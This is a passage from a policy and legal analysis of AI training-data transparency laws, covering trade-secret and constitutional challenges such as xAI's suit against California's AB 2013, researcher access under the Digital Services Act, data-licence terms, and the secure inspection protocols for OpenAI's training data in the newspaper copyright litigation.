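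The "enforcement gap" is about whether anyone makes companies disclose, and disclose truthfully. Campaigners often compare data summaries to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well American food labels work. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

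Training data is harder to check than the contents of a vitamin, because no laboratory test can produce a list of a model's sources. Even a reviewer who has the dataset can be misled by a simple text search, which misses paraphrases and translations. Developers also have a reason to disclose little, since a full summary may give copyright owners evidence for an expensive lawsuit, while an incomplete one risks a $2,500 penalty in California. The EU's much larger fines make an incomplete summary riskier, and the rush of summaries around August suggests that developers responded to them.

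Honest disclosure may not lead to better behaviour, a problem called the "impact gap". Most people won't read a list of thousands of sources, and those who do may have no alternative if every leading developer trains on most of the public web. Companies can also respond in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. A developer could similarly say that its data "may include" almost anything.

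Food labels have had successes too. When the United States began requiring labels to list trans fat in 2006, many manufacturers removed it from their products. But trans fat is a single measurable ingredient that manufacturers could replace, and there is no comparable measure of how a training set portrays older workers.

### What a list of sources leaves out

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that publishing complete lists of sources would still reveal little about why the data looks the way it does. Companies decide which pages their crawlers visit first and which material to throw away. Orr cites research showing that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised choices look like a tidy process, so readers can't see where the developer could have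 decided differently.

A 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues shows how much a filter can matter. They examined C4, a dataset that Google made from Common Crawl by, among other things, deleting every page that contained a word on a blocklist. They used software to estimate which dialect each document was in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in white-aligned English. If a dialect made up 1% of the text before such a filter, and the filter removed 42% of it and 6% of everything else, its share afterwards would be

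0.58 / (0.58 + 0.94 × 99) = 0.6%.

A developer could accurately describe this dataset as "Common Crawl, filtered for quality and safety". Dodge and colleagues found the problem because the original pages and the blocklist were both public.

California requires developers to say whether they cleaned their data and why, but a general statement of purpose seems to be enough. The EU template has a section on removing illegal content, but its instructions expressly exclude "data selection practices". The AI Office can ask for documentation of those practices, but the public can't. Orr's argument is therefore a fair criticism of what the two laws make public. However, publishing the full reasons for every choice would reveal much of what developers compete on, so this information is better suited to inspection than to publication.

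### What the summaries are good for

California has told the courts that its summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. Defenders of these laws don't claim that a summary amounts to an audit. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compares several EU summaries and finds that the questions about sources reveal meaningful differences between providers, although the size bands group very different models together.

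A good summary can help a buyer. The Polish project SpeakLeash says in its summary for Bielik, a modified Mistral model, that it trained the model on Polish and EU legal and administrative material and on Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages. A company planning to screen CVs in Poland would still have to test the model, but it would learn that the developer had thought about those languages and that legal texts may be a poor guide to how people describe their jobs.

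Regulators and litigants can also use summaries to work out where to look. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that without summaries, privacy watchdogs can't assess whether a model might have trained on sensitive data, and rightsholders can't check whether a company respected their wishes. If a summary had named LAION-5B, for example, readers of the Stanford audit would have known that the model's training set might include links to abuse images, without the developer having to open its own data.

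A published summary also gives others an account they can later check against the data. If an authority or an opposing expert inspects the data and finds that the summary left out large sources, the omission may itself break the law. Defenders of publication add that the work is manageable, since the small teams behind Apertus and SmolLM did it well.

These are good reasons to keep the summaries and to enforce the parts of the template that providers skip, especially the list of domains. None of the summaries would let a reviewer calculate an impact ratio or choose the less discriminatory of two models.

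### When disclosure goes item by item

Requiring much more disclosure has proved difficult. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have made developers give copyright owners a list of the owners' works used in training. An owner who didn't get the list could have sued for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. The state Assembly passed an amended version in 2025, but the Senate held it over to 2026.

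The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in 2025 that developers couldn't comply with the bill. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and most web pages carry no reliable record of their ownership or registration. The US Copyright Office keeps a register, but not a searchable collection of the works themselves that developers could match against their data. The group said that large companies might afford the lawyers and licences but start-ups and hobbyists could not, so the bill would strengthen the companies it was meant to control.

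Supporters answer that creators can't enforce their rights without knowing whether a developer used their work, and that only the developer can tell them. The bill also relies on requests from owners. A novelist can supply a book's title and text, and searching for one known work is much easier for the developer than identifying the owner of everything it holds. An OpenAI representative nonetheless told California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

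The Foundation's objection is strongest against listing every owner and weaker against answering individual requests. Even for individual requests, a developer would have to decide whether a long quotation in a review counts as using the book. Shen and colleagues call training-set membership an "inherently fuzzy concept" for this sort of reason.

Itemised disclosure also poses a problem for bias review, because publishing a list of the CV model's training data would reveal who had been looking for a job but not how the model treats them.

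### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data that isn't public. The requirement covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The researchers can publish their findings but not the confidential data behind them.

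Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what platforms do about those risks. Under this act, systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Applicants must also make their results available free of charge.

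The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media commission, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on a complete application. If it agrees, it sends the platform a reasoned request that specifies the data and the conditions of access, which can include working in a secure environment without taking a copy. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

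Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. An application filed that day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, not counting any delay from a platform's objection. Regulators publish an overview of each request they send, so outsiders can see what kind of data a project is meant to receive.

Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right of access to data that anyone can already see on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The fine suggests that the Commission is willing to enforce Article 40, but it doesn't show that researchers can get confidential data quickly.

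Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may cover some training data, and Shen and colleagues class the act as a source of partial access to such data. The act's preamble says that regulators checking a platform may ask for training data and algorithms "where appropriate". The preamble's next paragraph, which covers researchers, doesn't repeat those words, but Article 40 doesn't exclude training data. A researcher who suspected that a recommendation system showed better-paid jobs to men could plausibly ask for the data used to train it. The platform would probably reply that the data is a trade secret and offer a sample or a set of outputs instead.

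A researcher could send such a request to LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated, but not to the developer of the CV model, which isn't a platform. If the job site that licensed the CVs were large enough to be designated, the researcher might be able to study the same records there without the developer's permission.

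## Can trade secrecy or constitutional rights block an access requirement?

Companies that don't want outsiders to see their training data usually call it a trade secret. This objection is weak against a regulator who inspects the data in confidence, but stronger against a law that requires publication. In the United States, companies can also argue that forced publication takes their property without payment or compels them to speak. xAI is making both arguments against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries.

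### What counts as a trade secret

The American and European definitions of a trade secret are almost the same. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that people in the relevant field don't generally know and can't easily get, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

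Companies don't register trade secrets, so they can claim one for years before a court tests the claim. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any information can qualify, including a system prompt, knowledge of what doesn't work, or the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. Companies have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the diversity of their workforces.

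The CV model's training data would probably qualify as a trade secret. Each applicant knows what is in their own CV and may have sent it to dozens of employers, but a collection can meet both tests even if its parts are known separately. The record of who got interviews is even harder to find elsewhere. The secret may belong to the job site rather than the developer. An unaltered copy of Common Crawl wouldn't qualify, because anyone can download it, but a developer's method of choosing pages from it might.

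It is harder to say whether a list of data sources is a trade secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources their competitors aren't using. Naming an obscure archive could save a rival months of searching, but listing "public web pages" would save it no time. The think tank LawAI notes that secrecy is easier to claim for "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, than for general information.

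The weights of a closed model have the strongest claim to trade secret protection because they are expensive to produce and anyone who copied them could run the model immediately. A developer that releases its weights openly gives up this protection. Both legal systems allow competitors to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully, but reconstructing a large model through its API is difficult, and the terms of use often forbid it.

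A measured error rate has the weakest claim to trade secrecy. If clinics learned that the mole program misses 30% of melanomas on dark skin, the company would lose sales, but the number wouldn't help a rival build a better program. A rival could also buy the program and measure the rate itself. The EU directive's preamble refers more broadly to harm to a holder's business or financial interests, which gives a European company a slightly stronger argument. Detailed test results are more sensitive than a single rate, but companies still have to explain how disclosure would harm them. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the EU medicines agency's decision to release a clinical study report because the manufacturer had not shown concretely how the release would hurt it.

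### What happens when a regulator looks

A company can share a trade secret in confidence without losing legal protection, as it does with employees and suppliers who have promised not to disclose it. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality is in much the same position. Publication permanently ends the protection, because competitors can then use the information freely.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to maintain confidentiality and protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose of the request.

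The article doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. It also carries over the Trade Secrets Directive's exceptions, which include press freedom and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An authority could therefore warn clinics that the mole program misses cancers on dark skin. Whether the authority could routinely publish the 30% figure depends partly on whether an error rate is a trade secret.

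The EU Trade Secrets Directive deals mainly with people who steal or misuse secrets, and it gives companies no right to refuse a legal demand. Article 1 leaves in force any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. Article 3 makes it lawful to acquire or disclose a secret when the law requires or allows it. A company could still argue that a disclosure law interferes disproportionately with its property or its freedom to do business, both protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it would have to challenge the law itself. The Court of Justice was unsympathetic to blanket secrecy in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

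Confidential inspection still carries some risk, because officials can leak trade secrets and criminals can break into an agency's computers. US federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release, but neither law can make leaked information secret again. The risk of a leak is a good reason to let regulators examine data on the developer's machines when they don't need a copy.

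### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before they could sell their products. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data. In 1972 Congress let companies mark their trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing them. But in 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose most health and safety data, and to use one company's data when considering another's application.

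The Court held that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's depended largely on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, and the answer varied with when it had submitted the data.

| Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
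| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | Nothing, and it openly allowed disclosure | No |

The Court did not strike the law down even for the middle period. Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation, so the Court lifted the lower court's injunction.

For training data, this means that a developer has a poor claim if it builds a dataset after an access law takes effect, and a better one if it built the dataset earlier. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks it could help xAI that the California law reaches back to systems released in 2022. But Monsanto lost on its oldest data too, so a developer can't treat a legislature's past silence as a promise.

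Hattingh worries that new AI laws may be making that promise. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. If legislators later wanted to make those details public, developers could say they had invested relying on the redaction rule.

Monsanto had little reason to object when the agency used the company's data to evaluate the company's own products. Similarly, an inspector who counts the CVs from women over fifty in a dataset does not reduce the dataset's value. Monsanto did object to the agency's use of its data to help competitors, and the Court treated that as a possible taking too. An agency that used one company's expensive collection of skin images to approve a rival's program could face the same claim.

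### Cigarette recipes

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston held that a 1996 Massachusetts law was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority did not all give the same reasons. The law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and it allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health.

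Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, but the lead opinion found that they could reasonably expect it because, as Hattingh explains, American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. It also found that the state offered them little in return, since they could already sell cigarettes lawfully.

This is probably the best precedent for a developer that objects to publishing its full recipe, such as the exact share of each source in its training data. It is less helpful against a requirement to publish a general summary, which is closer to a label that lists "flavourings". The decision also doesn't bind courts in California.

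It remains unclear what a government must offer a company in return for its trade secrets. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a pesticide as a valuable benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it said that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could make conditional on giving up property. A court would have to decide which of these cases the sale of an AI model more closely resembles. A law that required approval before release, as the proposed MONITOR Act would, might make the comparison to *Monsanto* easier.

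xAI's motion also cites *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. The case supports the idea that the right to keep others out is itself property. But the Court added that a government can generally require reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence or similar benefit, so the decision is of limited use to a developer that wants to keep a safety inspector out.

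Inspections must also satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb to hand over monthly records on nearly all its hosts in the city, whether or not the city suspected them of anything. A demand is much more likely to hold up in court if the agency asks for specific data for a stated purpose and lets the company challenge the demand before a neutral judge.

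### xAI's case against California

xAI sued in December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and posted a brief summary of its training data the next day. It argued that the law would force it to reveal the sources, sizes, types and purposes of its datasets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports the company's claim that this amounts to an automatic taking, because it removes the right to exclude others from confidential information.

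xAI also argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that it favours some viewpoints by exempting security and military systems. Its third claim was that the law is too vague to follow.

The speech claim depends heavily on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
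- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, the most lenient, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

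PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge agreed that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed only a little and California had not ruled out enforcement.

The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets. It had accepted that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. Courts can accept details of a secret under seal, so a company can describe it to the judge without making it public.

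On speech, the judge began with strict scrutiny because the law makes developers address the public directly. He then found the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people choose between AI models. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he seemed inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but hesitated to use *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and said it was too early to tell whether California was requiring more than it needed, though he did not believe that information about training data was useless to every consumer. xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

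The vagueness claim also failed for now. xAI argued that the law doesn't define "dataset", but its own complaint used the word throughout without difficulty.

### Why bias makes a disclosure law harder to defend

xAI tried to show that AB 2013 was really an attempt to root out bias, which would have made the disclosures look more controversial. The judge answered that the language about bias came from one of the bill's supporters, the California Labor Federation, and that nothing in the law requires developers to discuss bias.

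Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and avoid asking for judgments on contested issues. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts could also block a law that asked developers whether their training data was biased, even though that is what a bias reviewer most wants to know. Asking how many of the CVs came from women would be safer. Asking for an impact ratio is somewhere in between. The ratio is a calculated number, but a company could object that the formula reflects a disputed idea of fairness.

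The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in November, when it ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy but can't, for now, require reports on indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The paused reports require more estimation and judgment than reports on a company's own emissions, which it can measure fairly directly.

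### The appeal

xAI appealed to the same court. In July, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. It argued that courts should review laws leniently when they require accurate information about commercial products. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

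The court heard the appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 doesn't set a clear limit, since it calls for a "high-level summary" without specifying how much detail is enough. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so even a ruling for California would leave the main claims undecided.

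A win for xAI would threaten laws that require publication more than laws that require access. Judge Bernal distinguished a duty to inform the public from a duty to report to the government, and letting an inspector search a dataset is even less like making a statement than reporting is. But the distinction has limits, because the court in the 2024 case applied strict scrutiny even though the social media companies had to send their reports to California's attorney general, who would then have published them.

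### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code. Under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020, a member country can't require access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. The similar clause in an earlier Pacific agreement, the CPTPP, covers only the source code of mass-market software. Supporters of these clauses want to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over code that local rivals could copy.

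The USMCA lets a regulator or court require source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Critics think the word "specific" limits this to cases where an authority already has a particular reason to investigate. On that reading, a country couldn't make every foreign developer of hiring software submit its code for an audit before sale. Kristina Irion, a scholar of trade and data law, warned in a 2021 study for German consumer groups that such clauses could restrict the EU's ability to regulate AI.

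On the opposing reading, "inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for routine checks, and an audit of one named product is specific enough. This seems more natural for a regulator's own audits. But the exception mentions only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities, so this reading doesn't help private auditors or academics. A law like New York City's would be more open to legal challenge if it gave hired auditors a right to source code.

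The EU has written broader exceptions. Its agreement with the United Kingdom allows access by courts, competition authorities and online safety regulators. Its agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, also allows access by conformity assessment bodies, before or after sale, and mentions laws on discrimination and bias. That wording would settle most of the dispute if other countries adopted it. The United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies, and negotiators left the clause out of the text they published the next year.

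These clauses obstruct bias review less than the dispute suggests. They mention source code, and sometimes algorithms, but not datasets. It is unclear whether they cover weights, as it is under Article 74. The clauses also protect only foreign owners, so an American developer can't use the USMCA against California. A foreign developer would normally have to persuade its own government to bring a case.

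### Does the law protect secrecy too much?

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, law professors at Oxford and New York University, argued in a 2026 article that much less secrecy about these systems is justified than most people assume. They regard the companies and agencies that make decisions with AI as agents of the public that may put their own interests before the public's. For example, a company might spend too little on accuracy for a small group of people and then cite trade secrecy to hide the result.

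They accept that trade secrecy can encourage investment by preventing rivals from copying. That protection is normally limited, because a rival can buy the product and work out how it was made, and a more expensive invention tends to take longer to copy. But a rival can't see most of the CV model's decisions or collect the job site's interview records, which the site gathered cheaply through its ordinary business. The difficulty of copying is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone invested. Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of such systems, so secrecy may reward a bad one. When a government pays a company to build a system from scratch, the price can already cover the cost of the research.

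Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences. The public would always get the system's outcomes by group and its "error profile", meaning its rates of false positives and false negatives, overall and for each major group. The mole program's profile would include its rates of missed melanomas on fair and dark skin. A large gap between groups would create a presumption that something is wrong, and the company would have to justify the gap or disclose more. A company that said it had never measured its errors would fail the minimum standard.

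Details that a rival could copy would go only to auditors, expert agencies or litigants under a protective order. Cofone and Strandburg concede that these reviewers may have interests of their own and advise considering who funds the auditors.

xAI sees the effect on investment very differently. It says AB 2013 gives competitors "a roadmap" to its models, while consumers care much more about how a model performs than about its datasets. If rivals can follow a developer to every good source it finds, the developer has less reason to look for the next one.

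The two sides disagree most directly about disclosing data sources. Cofone and Strandburg say the owner of a perfect tool for hiring engineers would have little to fear from disclosing its data, sources and labels. That seems too confident, because if the developer of the CV model named its job site, a competitor could approach the same site and perhaps outbid the developer for an exclusive licence. The developer could avoid most of this harm by naming the site only to a regulator and publishing the number of applicants in the data by sex and age group.

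Sokhansanj points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their California summaries without going to court, which weakens xAI's claim that the law necessarily exposes secrets. But OpenAI's summary was very general, so it shows only that a company can publish a summary that general without exposing secrets.

There is little direct evidence of how access requirements affect investment in AI, so the closest comparison may be with patents. Kim and Valentine studied an American law that made most patent applications public earlier, and reported in 2021 that innovation increased at companies whose rivals revealed more and decreased at companies that revealed more themselves. Their findings support arguments both for and against mandated access. The loss could be greater for training data, because a patent can still protect an invention after publication, while a trade secret loses its protection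 once published.

Rivals can copy little from an error rate, so the investment argument hardly applies to it. The argument applies much more strongly to weights and complete datasets, so inspection suits them better. The difficult cases are in between, such as Hattingh's example of a developer that invents an efficient safety test which rivals could copy once they knew its basic idea. Under the state bills that Hattingh examined in 2025, the developer could have redacted the whole description of the test.

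Hattingh would bar companies from redacting trade secrets that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and would let a state's attorney general contest redactions. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for discrimination, barring companies from redacting their error rates by group. Someone would still have to review the redactions, and a redacted document is harder to check than a published one. Even in published bias audits, New York City's consumer department found far fewer problems than the state comptroller's staff did.

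## Can a contract forbid copying and still allow review?

A contract can forbid copying and still allow review if it states separately what a reviewer may look at and what the reviewer may take away. Since 2024, parties to American lawsuits have inspected AI training data on this basis. Ordinary contracts rarely separate the two. The job site in the CV case, for example, forbade the developer to pass copies to others and probably did not consider auditors.

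### The data owner's licence

A data licence normally lists what the developer may do with the data and forbids the rest. Suppose the job site lets the developer use the CVs "to train and improve" its scoring model, but not reproduce them for any other purpose or share them with third parties.

The ban on reproduction is a smaller obstacle than the limits on what the data may be used for. A computer copies data into its memory whenever someone searches it, so a licence that allows training has to allow some copying. Whether it also permits a bias check depends on its wording. The law firm Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* points out that permission to "improve" or "enhance" a service can authorise a supplier to train models on a customer's data. Permission to improve a model could likewise cover a bias check that leads to a fix, but the job site could argue that a regulator's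 investigation isn't an improvement.

Whether the ban on sharing prevents review depends on its verb. A developer that may not "transfer copies" of the CVs can probably still let an auditor read them on its own screen, but doing so is a breach if the contract says the developer may not "disclose" the CVs or "make them available".

Confidentiality terms usually have an exception for disclosure required by law. The developer typically has to warn the data owner, disclose no more than the law requires, and cooperate if the owner asks for protection. The exception may not cover voluntary disclosure. A formal decision by the EU's AI Office requires disclosure, but a company may decline the office's simple requests, so a developer that answers one could be breaking its licence. New York's Local Law 144 doesn't entitle an employer's auditor to training data, so the exception wouldn't cover showing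 the auditor the CVs in that data.

If the licence has no such exception, the developer must still obey the statute. A contract between two companies can't cancel a regulator's powers, and Article 74 of the AI Act makes no exception for data licensed from others. The job site would also struggle to win damages. American contract law generally excuses a company from a promise that a government order prevents it from keeping, and courts refuse to enforce some promises that obstruct an investigation. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order against settlement terms that barred employees from talking to the EEOC about sexual harassment.

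In lawsuits that use the San Francisco federal court's template protective order, a party that has promised to keep someone else's information confidential must tell the owner when the other side asks for it. The owner then has 14 days to seek the court's protection. If it doesn't, the party may hand the information over. The job site could use those 14 days to ask that the CVs be reviewed in a locked room, but would find it harder to keep relevant CVs out of the case altogether.

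A data owner can still make review difficult without breaking any law. The licence might let the job site cancel after any disclosure, which would give a developer that needs next year's CVs a reason to resist the regulator. A duty to delete the CVs when the licence ends could hinder review more, because they might be gone before a regulator with full rights of access asks for them. The AI Act's duty to keep documentation doesn't cover the datasets.

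A developer that wants to invite an auditor voluntarily cannot rely on a legal duty to justify giving access, so it must ask the job site for permission unless the licence already allows such access.

### What the reviewer signs

Developers usually want a confidentiality agreement before a reviewer sees anything. The terms commonly cover where the reviewer works, what notes they may take, how they may use the material, what they must delete and what they may publish. Each term can protect the data or suppress the findings, depending on its wording.

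| Term | Protects the data | Can suppress findings |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | The reviewer works on the developer's machine | The developer chooses which files the reviewer sees |
| Notes | No CV text in notes | No figures in notes |
| Purpose | No use in a competing product | Only tests that the developer approves |
| Deletion | The reviewer deletes extracts afterwards | The reviewer also deletes the calculations behind the report |
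| Publication | The developer can remove confidential details | The developer must approve the report |

The deletion term is easy to overlook, but an auditor who has destroyed the calculations can't defend the report if the developer disputes it a year later. The San Francisco template handles this fairly well: each side must return or destroy confidential material within 60 days of the end of the case, but the lawyers may keep an archive of court papers and expert reports.

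Terms that suppress findings are older than AI. Some database companies forbid customers to publish speed tests without permission, in terms known as DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose results displeased Oracle. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a term that barred customers from publishing reviews without its consent. In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids standard-form terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or "performance assessments" of a product. The act doesn't cover contracts that the parties actually negotiated, so it would be little help to professional auditors, who have to negotiate their own protection, as some of the embedded evaluators at AI companies have done.

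Developers have good reason to want strong contract terms against copying. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are numbers that perform a function. If so, a reviewer who copied the weights without permission would not infringe copyright, and the developer would have to rely mainly on the confidentiality agreement and trade secret law.

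### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

The best evidence of how these terms work comes from copyright suits against AI developers. The plaintiffs want to know which of their works a developer trained on, and only the developer has the data. In one of the first inspection arrangements, authors suing OpenAI in California agreed to examine its data on a computer with no network connection, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the protocol.

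The New York Times and a group of other newspapers agreed on a similar protocol with OpenAI, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it in October 2024. The protocol came before the agreement on Microsoft's data and led to a long dispute.

The newspapers' lawyers and experts must give five days' notice of an inspection. OpenAI gets their names in advance, and each of them signs a confidentiality undertaking. If they want extra software, they must supply it seven days ahead. The software needs OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse.

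Reviewers show government identification, sign a log and enter a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office or another place the company chooses. They work on a laptop that connects only to the computer holding the data, and can leave searches running overnight if they give notice. OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying.

They take notes on a separate computer and, at the end of the day, copy them onto a drive under OpenAI's supervision. As in the Microsoft agreement, the notes may contain statistics and file names but not the data itself. If they need an extract for court, they save it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI can object, and the judge settles any dispute the parties can't resolve.

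Most of this would suit a bias review. A count of CVs from women over fifty is a statistic, so a reviewer could write it down. It is less clear whether a reviewer could search for a less discriminatory model, which requires training new versions on the data. The protocol provides for tools for "viewing and searching", although the experts can ask for more. OpenAI could also argue that a newly trained model is a record of the data and can't leave the room. A protocol for bias review should therefore allow reviewers to train models on the secured machine and leave with the accuracy and impact ratio of each one.

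### How the inspection went wrong

Within a month, both sides were complaining to the judge. In a joint letter with OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2024) reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to allow some software and had shut down searches that were still running. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection and found millions of the plaintiffs' works, but couldn't tell how many more there were. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to identify the works itself.

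OpenAI replied in the same letter that it had set up several hundred terabytes of text and installed hundreds of tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches by the newspapers' consultants. It also said the newspapers had asked for software to handle maps and audio, for some software that didn't exist, and for separate answers for each of nearly 20 million works, almost 500 million answers in all.

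Two weeks later, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The newspapers told the judge they had "no reason to believe" it was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspapers had requested a settings change, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive they shouldn't have used for storage. It says no data was lost and the newspapers only had to rerun their searches.

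In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. OpenAI had told the judge in September 2024 that it lacked the tools to search its training data efficiently, which was a main reason for the inspection. The newspapers say an OpenAI witness has since revealed that the company could search for their articles and had already done so. They want OpenAI to pay for the time they spent in the secure room, among other penalties. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

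The newspapers' motion is one side's account, and the public version redacts much of the key testimony. But the complaints in both filings are mainly about equipment, labour and candour, and neither side accuses anyone of taking data out of the room without permission. The rules on copying seem to have caused less difficulty. A reviewer negotiating a similar protocol should probably focus less on note-taking and more on who runs the searches, what happens when the machine fails, and whether the developer has already done the analysis.

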